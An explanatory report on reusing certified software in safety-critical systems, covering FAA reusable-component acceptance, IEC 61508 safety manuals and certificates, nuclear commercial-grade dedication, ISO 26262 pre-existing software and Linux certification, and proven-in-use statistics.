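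LynuxWorks hoped to finish the FAA acceptance process for LynxOS-178 as a reusable software component by August 2005. It had its acceptance letter by March 2006, when Electronicstalk covered the news in *RTOS gets the thumbs up for re-use* (2006). The company later received a second letter, for version 2.2.2, according to Design & Reuse's *FAA Reaffirms Approval of LynuxWorks LynxOS-178 Reusable Software Components RTOS*.

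A LynuxWorks executive told Aviation Today that one person can get through about 20 lines of code a day at this level of scrutiny, and that an operating system kernel may have 100,000 to 200,000 lines. At that rate, one person would need 5,000 to 10,000 working days, or roughly 23 to 45 years, to get through a kernel.

Nick Bloom of Rockwell Collins said that getting reused software approved by a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification. He was describing the older practice that AC 20-148 was supposed to improve. BAE Systems examined the AC 20-148 route for components of its S-92 helicopter flight controls and concluded that it would cost more for that application. Leo Moran, the company's director of software engineering, thought it could pay off across four or five very similar applications.

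A simple calculation shows why the number of projects matters so much. Let the effort of the first ordinary certification be 1, and let each later approval under the old practice cost r. Preparing a component for formal reuse adds e to the first project and lowers the cost of each later one to s. Over n projects, formal reuse is cheaper if

(n − 1)(r − s) > e

Bloom's estimate suggests that r is at least 0.5, but the other values here are guesses. If e is 0.6, formal reuse pays off from the fifth project onwards when s is 0.3, and from the fourteenth when s is 0.45. The first applicant also bears the extra cost, while later users, perhaps its competitors, receive much of the benefit.

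Companies could also reuse certification work without the new route. Green Hills Software said it had delivered certification packages for its operating system, or variations of it, 15 times under the traditional approach. Honeywell gained a single TSO authorization for its whole Primus Epic system and reused the package from airplane to airplane. Existing software was a poor candidate for the new route because the FAA did not intend to issue letters retroactively for DO-178B compliance alone. Aviation Today gave the example of a graphics library built for airplanes that never bank beyond 90 degrees. The developer would have to find and describe that assumption before offering the library for other aircraft.

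Suppliers have been more enthusiastic. Lynx, as LynuxWorks is now known, says acceptance lets later users deploy a component "without the added cost and risk of re-certification". This overstates the benefit, because AC 20-148 leaves a lot of work to the integrator. *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026) likewise claims that modular systems can significantly lower recertification costs. These claims and the 2005 estimates are plausible, but none compares a project that used an acceptance letter with a similar one that did not, so the actual saving remains uncertain.

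AC 20-148 is probably still in force in late 2026. The FAA's online listing showed it as active in January, and DDC-I described it in May as the framework for reusing certified programs. The circular refers to DO-178B, and if an applicant proposes another means of compliance, the FAA decides whether the circular applies. A project under DO-178C should therefore confirm with the FAA that it applies before counting on any credit.

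## Compliant items, safety manuals and SIL certificates under IEC 61508

The FAA accepts a reusable component only after a product or piece of equipment that contains it has gained approval. Under IEC 61508, a supplier can have a component assessed before any system that contains it is approved. For example, a company can develop an operating system for industrial controllers without a particular plant in mind, pay an outside body to assess it, and sell it to anyone with a manual that sets out the conditions of use.

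In IEC 61508, a compliant item is any item for which someone claims compliance with clauses of the standard. Compliant items are typically elements, the parts of a safety system that each perform part of a safety function. A pressure transmitter and a controller's operating system are both elements.

### Why a component has no SIL of its own

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so the supplier of an operating system can claim only a systematic capability (SC) for its product. Systematic capability ranges from SC 1 to SC 4, and an SC 3 element is suitable for a SIL 3 function.

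Under IEC 61508, a systematic capability (SC) grade applies only to a specified task, and only if the integrator follows the manual. An SC 3 operating system used against its manual has no established capability in that use, not even SC 2.

A SIL 3 function needs more than software with a systematic capability of 3 (SC 3). Random hardware failures must also be rare enough, and the hardware needs enough redundancy or self-testing to satisfy separate rules. Integrators can sometimes use an element with a lower systematic capability by pairing it with another. Under Part 2 of the standard, two SC 2 elements can count together as SC 3 if a fault in one cannot defeat the function by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same program do not count as independent. Combining SC 2 elements raises the systematic capability by one level at most, however many the integrator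 adds. The template for assessors from The 61508 Association (2024), a British industry group, includes a check that the combination's systematic capability equals the SIL of the function.

Suppliers sometimes blur the distinction. In May 2025 the software company Codethink shared an assessment of its Linux-based operating system under a headline that included SIL 3. In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, an exchange on a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) congratulated the company but could not find out what the system was supposed to be suitable for.

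Martyn Thomas, another participant, asked whether most of such an assessment could be reused for a different safety function. Ladkin answered that ideally it could, and he sketched how. Suppose a safety function of SIL x operates continuously, and make the conservative assumption that any failure of the operating system defeats it. Writing λ for the rate of dangerous failures per hour, his reasoning amounts to

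λ(operating system) + λ(application) + λ(hardware) < 10^−(x + 4)

For SIL 3 the limit is 10⁻⁷. If the hardware uses up 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the application 3 × 10⁻⁸, the operating system must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁸. A supplier could then establish the operating system's rate once, and each integrator would only have to do the addition. (Even then, the rate would apply only to similar operational profiles.)

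Ladkin sees two obstacles. Users of IEC 61508 treat numerical failure rates for software as taboo, and he says he does not understand why. The more serious obstacle is that nobody can dependably assess whether a given program meets such a rate. An assessor can say that the developers used certain methods, that engineers currently believe these methods make software more dependable, and that historical evidence supports the belief, although Ladkin says most of that evidence is missing.

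Systematic capability is therefore largely a grade for methods and records. Much useful software has poor records, but the standard offers other ways to qualify it.

### Three routes for existing software

Clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3 covers existing software that will carry out all or part of a safety function. As quoted in *Learnings from Working on Safety Certification in the Open* (2025), a talk about the open-source operating system Zephyr, the clause requires the software to qualify by one of three routes. All three routes also require a safety manual.

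Route 1S, compliant development, is for software that its developers built to IEC 61508. The evidence is the ordinary output of a careful project: safety requirements, a design that traces back to them, reviews, test results and records of every change. How rigorous the work must be depends on the target level. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) reproduces an informal scale from the standard:

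| Rigour | Meaning | Example | Recommended minimum for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective criteria for accepting the result | Testing guided by the tester's judgement | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Testing with a measure of how much of the code the tests reach | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | Formal proof | SIL 4, which calls for the highest rigour available |

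Route 2S, proven in use, replaces much of this with operating history, provided that the old use closely matches the new one. The 2010 edition used the criteria in Part 2, which excludes software. In 2016 the IEC published a technical specification with criteria for software, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions.

Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development, is for software whose developers did not follow the standard and whose history is too short for route 2S. Someone has to produce much of the missing evidence afterwards:

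- a full specification of what the software must do in its new application, as precise as for any other element of the same systematic capability
- a design description precise enough to check against that specification
- documented reviews and tests that cover all parts of the code
- a list of the credible ways the software could fail, with a defence against each
- evidence that functions the new system does not need cannot interfere with safety

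The 61508 Association suggests removing unneeded functions, disabling them, isolating them by partitioning, or testing extensively to show that they cause no interference.

Codethink explains why open-source software needs route 3S. The standard's software requirements assume that developers know what their program is for and how it contributes to a system's safety goals. Open-source developers typically publish code for anyone to use for any purpose, with no warranty, and leave integrators to decide whether it suits their system. The certification company exida has proposed a scheme for such software in *OSS Qualification & Certification for SIL 2 / ASIL B*, which does not extend to the two highest levels of IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. The company's assessment of Codethink's system went higher, up to SIL 3.

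Suppliers can also combine routes. The 61508 Association gives the example of a program whose old release has a long and satisfactory history. The supplier can justify that release by route 2S, assess the changes made since by route 3S, and develop all future changes by route 1S. This lets a supplier bring an old product under the standard without rewriting it.

Evidence from route 1S is the easiest to reuse in later projects, because most of it describes how the supplier built the component. Route 3S starts from the requirements of a new application, and a second application may have different ones. A supplier can instead write requirements for an assumed application and leave each integrator to check that they match the real one, an arrangement that ISO 26262 formalises for cars. The assessment then carries over only to applications where those assumptions hold, so integrators have to be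 able to find them.

### What the safety manual contains

Annex D of Part 3 sets out the contents of a software safety manual. The table below applies the Association's checklist to a hypothetical software library that reads three pressure transmitters and sends a valve the command to close.

| Subject | Entry in the invented manual |
|---|---|
| Identification | Version 3.2 only, with a checksum to confirm it |
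| Configuration | One named processor family, one compiler version and a fixed list of compiler options |
| Competence | The integrator's engineers must have experience of real-time programming |
| Limits | The controller must call the library at least every 20 milliseconds |
| Assumptions | The three transmitters have separate power supplies |
| Known defects | The event log shows the wrong date after a restart; the valve command is unaffected |
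| Response to faults | If two readings are invalid, the library orders the valve to close |
| Left to the integrator | Measure the total response time on the finished system |

In the safety manual, the supplier must separate mandatory instructions from recommended ones. The mandatory instructions include any remaining risks that the supplier passes on to the integrator. If the supplier delivers source code, the manual also needs build instructions and the version numbers of the tools that produce the executable. The supplier must also state its security strategy or admit that it has not considered security.

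Every claim in the manual needs supporting evidence. This may come from the supplier's records, or the integrator may create or supplement it. According to the 61508 Association, software cannot be used in a safety-related system if no evidence is available to support an assessment of it.

A manual like this resembles the "declaration of limitation" that the Ariane inquiry board wanted for every critical device, and the list of assumptions in an FAA acceptance letter. But the FAA's letter follows a real project, in which an integrator has already tried to satisfy the assumptions. Industrial suppliers may write their manuals before they have any customers, so they have to guess which conditions will cause trouble.

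### A missed condition

Suppose an integrator buys the example library for a chemical tank. When the pressure passes its limit, the safety function must close the inlet valve within 2 seconds or the tank may burst. The function needs SIL 3, and the library is certified for SC 3.

Electrical noise sometimes makes a transmitter read high for an instant. To avoid needless shutdowns, the library orders the valve to close only after it has seen high pressure on five calls in a row. If the pressure passes the limit just after one call, the library needs five more. At the manual's interval of 20 milliseconds this takes at most

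5 × 0.02 = 0.1 seconds

The valve itself takes 0.8 seconds to close, so the whole response takes 0.9 seconds.

The integrator's controller runs all its programs every 500 milliseconds, which was fine for its previous work. The engineer who selected the library had read the certificate but not the page of the manual that gives the calling interval. The library now needs up to

5 × 0.5 = 2.5 seconds

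and the valve closes after 3.3 seconds, which is too late.

During commissioning, a technician simulates high pressure and watches the valve close. The test passes because nobody times it. Adding a fourth transmitter would not help, because the delay comes from the interval between calls to the library. The certificate is still accurate, and the library behaves as it did in its supplier's tests. However, the calling interval was part of the contract's assumptions (A), which the new controller does not meet.

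The manual stated this limit plainly, unlike the limit in Ariane's software, and reading it would have been enough to avoid the mistake. The integrator could also have caught the mistake late in the project by measuring the total response time, the last task in the manual.

### Assessment and certificates

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment but not a certificate. In the assessment, competent people who did not do the work judge whether it achieved the required safety. The assessors' minimum independence depends on the SIL. At SIL 1, an independent person is enough. SIL 2 calls for an independent person or an independent department, and SIL 3 for an independent department or an independent organisation. At both levels, the more independent option suits novel or complex designs better. SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation.

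Even an "independent organisation" can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources, so a large manufacturer can comply with the standard without hiring a certifier.

Suppliers who sell to many customers have a commercial reason to hire a certifier even where none is required, since each customer would otherwise have to examine the evidence itself or take the supplier's word for it. The best-known certifiers include exida and several German inspection companies that share the name TÜV. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products. They examine the certifier's competence, procedures and impartiality but do not reassess each product.

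A typical certificate covers one named product and version. It states the systematic capability that the certifier found and refers to the manual for the conditions of use. For devices that include hardware, the certifier usually also reviews an analysis of random failure rates. In the Codethink assessment, exida checked the company's safety case (its written argument that the system is safe enough) against the applicable requirements of IEC 61508. It also audited the development processes and the documents they produced.

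Under the 61508 Association's guidance, assessors check that the certified release and its settings match those in the new system before they accept a certificate for reused software. They also check that the software is compatible with the new hardware, build tools and networks. Finally, they check the certificate's scope, because a certificate for a communications product may exclude the protocol stack, which formats and exchanges messages. These checks all depend on the integrator's design, so no certifier can do them in advance.

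### Objections to certificates

Suppliers choose and pay their certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is accreditation, which a certifier may lose if it cannot show impartiality. The 61508 Association also publishes templates listing the evidence to look for, so that results depend less on any one assessor's interests and preferences. These safeguards probably prevent the worst abuses, but they don't remove the incentive to be lenient.

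The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, contributed to the meetings that produced the templates but has not formally endorsed them. Its inspectors can still decide that such an assessment is not enough evidence that software is safe.

Another complaint is that buyers read the certificate without the manual, as in the tank example. Under the standard, the grade is void unless the conditions in the manual are met, as certifiers can point out. But "SIL 3" in large type on a data sheet encourages buyers to treat the grade as a property of the product. Certifiers could reduce the problem by printing the most restrictive conditions on the certificate.

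Critics also object that outsiders often cannot see the assessment report, so they struggle to tell whether the assessment was thorough. Suppliers are understandably secretive, since a detailed report may reveal how a product works. Some reports are public, however. One participant in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* linked to exida documents for industrial flowmeters and pressure transmitters, and argued that they make clear which requirements the certificate covers. Codethink also released exida's report on its operating system. Published reports help readers check the scope of an assessment, but usually not the underlying evidence.

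Ladkin's more basic objection is that confirming a supplier followed the recommended methods means little if those methods do not produce dependable software, even when the certifier is honest and competent. Answering this requires data on how certified products perform in the field, which the American nuclear industry had good reason to look for.

### Certificates in US nuclear plants

American nuclear plants normally buy safety equipment from suppliers with a nuclear quality assurance programme. Makers of ordinary industrial controllers often have no such programme, but plants can still use their products through commercial-grade dedication. Arndt (2019), in *Dedication of Digital COT Components for Use in U.S. Nuclear Industry*, describes this process as giving reasonable assurance that a commercial item will perform its safety function. The item then counts as equivalent to one made under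 a nuclear quality assurance programme.

The usual guidance for digital equipment comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is funded largely by electricity companies. It has the buyer check physical characteristics, such as size and model number, and performance characteristics, such as response time. The Nuclear Energy Institute noted in an early draft of its own guidance (NEI, 2017) that EPRI also adds a category called dependability, which includes reliability and built-in quality. A buyer cannot establish these by inspecting and testing the finished device, so buyers have traditionally had to survey the supplier's development process, which is expensive and requires the supplier's cooperation.

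NEI 17-06, guidance from the nuclear industry's trade association, lets a buyer rely on the SIL certification process instead of conducting its own survey, according to slides by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC describes the method as applying to certificates from accredited third parties, so a supplier's own declaration would not be enough.

NEI issued Revision 1 in December 2021. The NRC (2022) announced in November 2022 that it had endorsed the document, with clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.250. In the draft guide, *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*, NRC staff present the approach as an acceptable way to meet the dedication requirements "in part".

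The endorsement has important limits. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, concluded that the guidance was sufficient for the dependability portion of dedication, but buyers still have to check the physical and performance characteristics. In aviation terms, a buyer with the certificate gets credit for one objective but must still meet the others. Dependability is a sensible objective to choose because it mostly concerns the supplier's development process, which is the same for every buyer.

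The industry supported its case with an EPRI review of field data from software-based platforms, meaning controllers together with the general-purpose software that their makers supply. The platform software had been developed to SC 3, and the platforms had more than 1.6 billion combined hours of operation. EPRI found no evidence that any platform had suffered a common-cause failure due to software, in which one mistake disables several channels at once. According to the industry's summary, SIL-certified equipment also achieves the reliability targets for its level.

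SIL 3 allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a continuously operating function, or 16 to 160 failures over 1.6 billion hours. Zero is well below that range, but the comparison favours the platforms because the SIL 3 figure covers dangerous failures of every kind, while EPRI counted only one kind. A common-cause failure also involves a group of channels. If the total counts individual units and these worked in groups of three, the platforms accumulated only about 530 million group-hours, and the range falls to between 5 and 53.

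The result also depends on what users reported. The 61508 Association warns in its guidance on route 2S that under-reporting from the field can distort fault rates. Operators who restart a controller and carry on may never tell the manufacturer. Common-cause failures are harder to overlook than failures of single units, so under-reporting probably matters less here than it would in a count of all software faults.

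The larger gap is the lack of similar records for uncertified platforms. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the good performance came from following IEC 61508 and how much from the manufacturers' general competence. The nuclear industry also extended the conclusion from platform software to application software, the logic that engineers write for a particular plant. Platform software runs in thousands of installations, so users have many chances to expose its faults, while a plant's application may run in only one. Mistakes in the application can also start with requirements that no platform supplier has seen. The EPRI data are good evidence for trusting certified platforms but much weaker evidence for trusting the applications that run on them.

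Even so, the review supplies some of the historical evidence that Ladkin found missing. It supports using certificates roughly as the NRC does, to replace a visit to the supplier but not an examination of the plant.

### The third edition

As of December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is apparently still current, but the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for its replacement. National committees voted on a draft of Part 3 between February and May 2025. According to the IEC's listing for the new Part 3, the IEC registered the final draft on 1 June 2026 and voting closed on 13 November. Voting on Part 2 closed the same day.

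The new Part 3 incorporates the 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4, which would give software proven-in-use requirements at the levels where it had none. The new part also clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element has achieved, and adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). While designing the software architecture, developers will have to analyse how the software could fail, instead of leaving this to the functional safety assessment. Certificates normally name the edition that the assessor used, so integrators will probably have to work with certificates to both editions for some years.

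## Pre-existing software in cars under ISO 26262

Engineers working to ISO 26262 normally start from a vehicle. They analyse its hazards, give each one an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and derive the software's requirements from the hazards and their ASILs. A supplier that wants to sell one operating system to ten car makers has no particular vehicle to analyse, so it develops the software to ISO 26262 against assumed safety requirements. A component developed this way is called a safety element out of context (SEooC).

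The term "safety element out of context" is slightly misleading, because nobody can develop a component without any context. *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026) illustrates this with the probability that a car will fall on your head. It is close to zero for most people, but a mechanic working under a lift should probably assume a higher probability.

The supplier has to guess what the vehicle will require of the component, such as a reaction within a certain time, and what the vehicle will provide, such as a separate timer that restarts a frozen processor. The integrator later compares these guesses with the actual vehicle. If the vehicle requires more than the supplier assumed, the component's guarantee (G) is too weak. If the vehicle lacks something the supplier relied on, it does not meet the component's assumptions (A). Suppliers list these conditions as "assumptions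 of use", typically in the safety manual.

### When the vehicle needs a faster reaction

Suppose a supplier sells software that monitors the torque of an electric motor and cuts the current if the torque is wrong. The supplier designed it for a family car and assumed that cutting the current within 100 ms of a fault would be soon enough. The software takes up to 70 ms to detect the fault and 30 ms to stop the current, which just meets the assumed requirement.

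An integrator wants to use this software in a light sports car with a stronger motor. The integrator's hazard analysis shows that the current must stop within 50 ms. The component works as its supplier promised, but it takes 100 ms to stop the current.

The cheapest remedy is to reconfigure the software. If the supplier's manual allows the check to run twice as often, detection takes 35 ms and the whole reaction takes

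35 + 30 = 65 ms

which is still too long. Even more frequent checks would use more processor time. They could also produce false alarms, and losing power suddenly on a motorway is a hazard too.

The integrator could change the car instead. The danger comes from the speed the car gains before the current stops, which is roughly acceleration multiplied by time. Halving the motor's maximum torque halves the acceleration and so doubles the time available, to 100 ms. Hardware that the original fault cannot override must enforce the limit, and the reduced torque may make the car harder to sell.

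Alternatively, the integrator can add a separate current limiter that acts within 20 ms. The 50 ms requirement then applies to the limiter, so the integrator must develop it to the ASIL of that requirement and show that one fault cannot disable both the limiter and the software. The supplier could also make a faster version of the software. The new version would refine the old contract and still suit earlier customers, but the supplier would have to repeat the work that the change affects.

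Finally, the integrator can re-examine the 50 ms figure, which may be lower than necessary. If track tests supported 70 ms, the reconfigured software would be fast enough. Raising the figure is legitimate if the tests are sound, although a team that has already bought the component has a motive to find a larger number.

### Qualifying finished software

Many useful programs were not developed under ISO 26262, either for a real vehicle or for an assumed one. Clause 12 of Part 8 lets an integrator qualify such a program after it has been developed. *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW* (Lisner, Peikenkamp and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps under the standard's first edition. The integrator needs a specification of the component and evidence that the component meets it, suits its intended use, and was developed according to an appropriate national or international standard.

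The documentation has to cover more than the component's normal functions. It describes:

- the requirements, interfaces and configuration
- dependencies on other software, and how to integrate the component
- how the component reacts under abnormal operating conditions
- known defects and ways to work around them

The integrator then tests the component against all its requirements, in normal operation and when something fails. The tests must not reveal any error that could violate a safety requirement. For ASIL D, the integrator also checks how much of the code's structure the tests cover, and adds tests or justifies the gaps. The results apply only to the unchanged code, in a stated configuration and environment, up to a stated ASIL. Someone must also check that these results are valid for the new use.

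Testing software from the outside against a list of requirements works well for a function that calculates a checksum, because an engineer can write its full specification on a page and test it thoroughly in an afternoon. A function whose behaviour depends on 10 yes-or-no conditions has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to test. With 40 conditions there are about 10¹², which would take 35 years at a thousand tests per second. An operating system of millions of lines has far more than 40 conditions, and its behaviour also depends on the order in which programs happen to run, so this kind of testing covers very little of what it can do.

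The rule about unchanged code is also awkward for an operating system connected to the internet, which needs frequent security fixes, whereas a checksum function may stay the same for twenty years.

### The difficulties with larger software

Car makers wanted to reuse large programs anyway. Toennemann (2023) wrote in a SAFECOMP position paper, *Qualification of Complex Pre-existing Software for Safety-critical Automotive Systems*, that re-engineering a whole element often takes less effort than qualifying the existing one. This applies to companies' own older projects as well as to open-source software. Rewriting a program also loses whatever users had learned about the old version's faults.

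Missing records cause much of the trouble. Paoloni and Ahmann (2025) list requirements, architecture and design documents, traceability, and test and coverage reports for automotive use among the challenges with open-source software. They add that projects follow many different processes, often loosely, and that there is no standard way to measure the resulting quality.

Toennemann hoped to turn the way such projects work into an advantage. Version control, for example, can record who changed and reviewed each line, which is more detail than some conventional projects keep. He aimed for at least as much safety evidence as conventional development provides, with companies collaborating on shared libraries, but he did not claim to have achieved this. He linked his work to a specification that ISO was then drafting.

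### Classifying software by process and complexity

ISO approved ISO/PAS 8926 after about two years of work, according to ELISA's *ISO-PAS 8926 Overview and ISO 26262 3rd ed. Activity Planning* (2023). ISO published it in January 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS) titled *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements*. It covers existing software that was neither built to order for the project nor developed under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

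The integrator rates two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which ISO calls provenance, mostly concerns the development process, because a poor process makes mistakes more likely. The second is complexity, because complexity makes mistakes harder to find. The two ratings together give a class:

| | P1: the process followed a recognised standard | P2: the process has gaps, but they are acceptable or manageable | P3: all other cases |
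|---|---|---|---|
| C1: no measure indicates high complexity | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2: complexity is high, but acceptable or manageable | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3: all other cases | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

The integrator follows clause 12 for Class I software and has to define further safety activities for Class II. The class can change in two cells. P1 with C2 may count as Class I if the development records suggest that complexity poses little risk, and P2 with C1 becomes Class II if closing the gaps takes additional safety work. Software whose requirements have different ASILs can be Class I only if the integrator treats all of it at the highest of those ASILs.

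Both classes need an impact analysis of the component in its new environment. The analysis covers the ASIL of the requirements that the component must meet, its interfaces, timing, configuration data and existing documents. It also covers unneeded functions. If the integrator cannot remove one through the configuration, tracing the calls in the code can show that the function does not interfere with anything important.

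For Class II, the integrator evaluates whether the component is suitable, verifies its use in the new design, and controls later changes. If the design documents lack the detail needed to judge the component's effect, the integrator reconstructs the design from the available material and identifies the component's parts. The integrator may then be able to assign the strictest requirements to a few parts instead of the whole component.

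ISO leaves the measures of complexity to the integrator. The *Component Classification Guideline* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for vehicles, uses the same grid and gives example measures. For code in the Rust programming language, fewer than 1,000 lines does not count as high complexity, about 1,000 is high but manageable, and more is unmanageable. The guideline also measures the number of lines that bypass Rust's safety checks, test coverage, and the number of public functions. It does not yet set thresholds for C++.

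Under these rules a 4,000-line compression library would be too complex as it stands. S-CORE's engineers would derive an architecture from the source code, divide the library into parts and classify each one, repeating this until the parts were simple enough. Tests of the finished platform would then check that the parts worked together. For a library this is manageable. A million-line kernel would need at least 1,000 parts, which could interact in

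1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

different pairs. Most of those pairs never interact, but somebody has to establish which ones do.

S-CORE's guideline is also more lenient than ISO in one respect. ISO reserves P1, the top rating, for software whose development process followed an appropriate standard, or another functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. S-CORE gives P1 if the rules, documents and passing tests on its checklist exist, so a well-run volunteer project could earn it without having followed any standard.

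Most of the difficult cases depend on judgement. ISO advises against only one of the nine combinations, so an integrator can use software of unmanageable complexity if it persuades the assessor that the gaps in the development process are manageable. ISO requires a written rationale for each rating and suggests starting with a conservative rating when the right one is unclear. Companies can also set their own upper limit on complexity. Fixed thresholds in the specification would have been arbitrary, but without them, two competent teams may put the same program in different classes.

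### Linux in safety-related vehicle systems

Linux is the hardest test of this scheme because thousands of people have contributed to it, mostly for purposes unrelated to cars. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project, develops processes and tools for building Linux-based systems that could gain safety certification. It does not offer a certified Linux, so its aim is more modest than some of the advertising in this field.

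Ahmann, who chairs ELISA's technical steering committee, is sceptical of the argument, often made by supporters, that Linux must be trustworthy because it already runs in so many products. He calls the proven-in-use route, clause 14 of Part 8, "very questionable" for open-source software because it needs evidence about the same item in a comparable safety context. Driver-assistance systems do run Linux, but their versions are heavily customised and provide little evidence about anyone else's.

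Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Linux, instead sought certification in stages:

- In June 2024 it announced that exida had certified the Linux mathematics library to ASIL B, according to exida's *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification* (2024).
- In January 2025 it announced certification of a group of subsystems for "mixed criticality", as exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025) reports. This concerns keeping ordinary programs from disturbing safety-related ones on the same computer.
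- In May 2025 Red Hat announced that its whole In-Vehicle Operating System had gained certification to ASIL B, as a safety element out of context.

The May 2025 certificate is a considerable achievement because it covers an operating system, not just a small library that clause 12 might have handled. But ASIL B is the second-lowest of the four levels, and steering and braking functions often need ASIL D. The certificate also applies only to Red Hat's product on particular hardware, beginning with the Renesas R-Car S4 chip, and customers must satisfy the assumptions of use. It does not cover Linux that a car maker downloads from the internet.

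The restriction to particular hardware is sensible. Ahmann gives the example of Arm's Trusted Firmware, low-level software that can stop a processor for security reasons. Even with excellent evidence about Linux, an integrator could lose a safety function because this firmware had stopped the processor running it.

Red Hat says it worked with exida to develop and validate a new approach to certifying complex open-source software. exida, which is accredited, then issued the certificate. A new kind of assessment probably needs close discussion between supplier and certifier, but a certifier that helped devise a method is less independent when it judges the result. Outsiders would have more confidence if a second certifier reached the same conclusion.

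Security updates are another open question because frequent fixes conflict with evidence about unchanged code. Red Hat has aimed since 2021 to offer a "continuously certified" Linux, which would address this conflict, but it did not explain in its 2025 announcement how much work each update will need.

Other companies have made different claims. In *Fitting Automotive Quality and Safety Expectations to Free and Open Source Software*, Schlosser, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2024) describe an approach for EB corbos Linux, which builds on the Ubuntu distribution. They say it allows assessment under functional safety standards and ASPICE, a scheme for assessing car makers' and suppliers' software processes. Codethink's headline about its Linux-based system named ASIL D as well as SIL 3, and Ladkin's complaint that the headline is vague applies to both.

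A much smaller program may reach ASIL D sooner. According to Ahmann, the company Kernkonzept expected L4Re to be certified at that level in the last quarter of 2026. L4Re is a hypervisor, which is software that keeps several operating systems apart on one computer. A hypervisor could isolate Linux from safety functions that need a higher ASIL.

Integrators can use Linux in a high-ASIL function without giving it full responsibility. Linux might calculate a steering angle while a small, independent monitor blocks any angle outside safe limits. Under the standard's rules for splitting a requirement between independent elements, the monitor can meet the ASIL and Linux needs only ordinary quality management. Ahmann lists this approach among the options to "handle with care". The approach works only if engineers can state the safe limits simply and the car has a safe fallback.

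Critics doubt that open-source software was designed for safety-critical work. Niedermeier, of the file-system company Tuxera, argues that open-source file systems often lack predictable timing, safety documents and long-term support. Developers wrote most of them for servers or consumer devices, where a sudden loss of power matters less. Tuxera sells an alternative and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument matches ELISA's own list of missing documents.

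Those documents are also expensive to produce, and suppliers rarely give them away. Ahmann notes that the source code of such projects is typically public while the safety evidence is often behind a paywall. He advises integrators to read a certificate carefully and try to get the full assessment report. His example is Qt Safe Renderer, a product for drawing warning lights on a screen. Its certificate covers ISO 26262's software part up to ASIL D, but for the other standards it refers to tool qualification, which may not help someone who wants to run the product in a device.

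### The third edition

ISO/PAS 8926 may become part of ISO 26262, but this is not yet settled. Ward (2025), of the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, listed integrating such documents as one of the challenges for the next edition. By March 2026, Ahmann was describing the specification as on its way into that edition.

A 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 began on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still includes qualification of software components and proven in use. It has no separate entry for complex pre-existing software, so the drafters may have put the new material under an existing heading or in another part. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* predicted publication no earlier than 2027, and the ballot dates make an early 2027 release unlikely.

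The draft exempts components that are already released or under development when the new edition appears. If a supplier later changes such a component, the draft requires it to adapt its safety work to the change. The new edition would therefore affect a frequently updated system such as Linux much sooner than a checksum function that never changes.

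## Proven in use: the rules and the statistics

A proven-in-use claim, like the one Ahmann doubts for Linux, substitutes operating history for some of the evidence about a component's development. ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and DO-178C all allow some version of this claim. The claimant must show that the history is long enough and that the past use resembles the new one. At the highest integrity levels, only products that sell in very large numbers can accumulate enough operating hours, and resemblance is difficult to show at every level.

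### Counting failure-free hours

Take a program that has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour, each independent of the last. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. (A program's mistakes are not random, but the inputs that expose them may arrive more or less at random, and that is enough for the mathematics.) The chance that the program runs for t hours without failing is

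e^(−λt)

If the true rate were λ or worse, a clean record of t hours would have at most this probability. An engineer who wants confidence C that the rate is below λ sets the probability equal to 1 − C and solves for t:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The numerator of this fraction is about 1.2 for 70% confidence, 3 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineer needs about 1.2 × 10⁹ failure-free hours for 70% confidence and 3 × 10⁹ for 95%. A thousand units running continuously accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so they need about 342 years to reach 3 × 10⁹ hours. A single failure raises the requirement for 95% confidence to 4.7 × 10⁹ hours, or about 540 years for the same units.

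The hours in ISO 26262 and in Annex D of IEC 61508's Part 7, which covers the statistics of operating experience, follow from the same formula:

| Standard | Level | Rate to show, per hour | Confidence | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 70% | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 70% | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 3 × 10⁶ |
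| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 95% | 3 × 10⁷ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 95% | 3 × 10⁸ |
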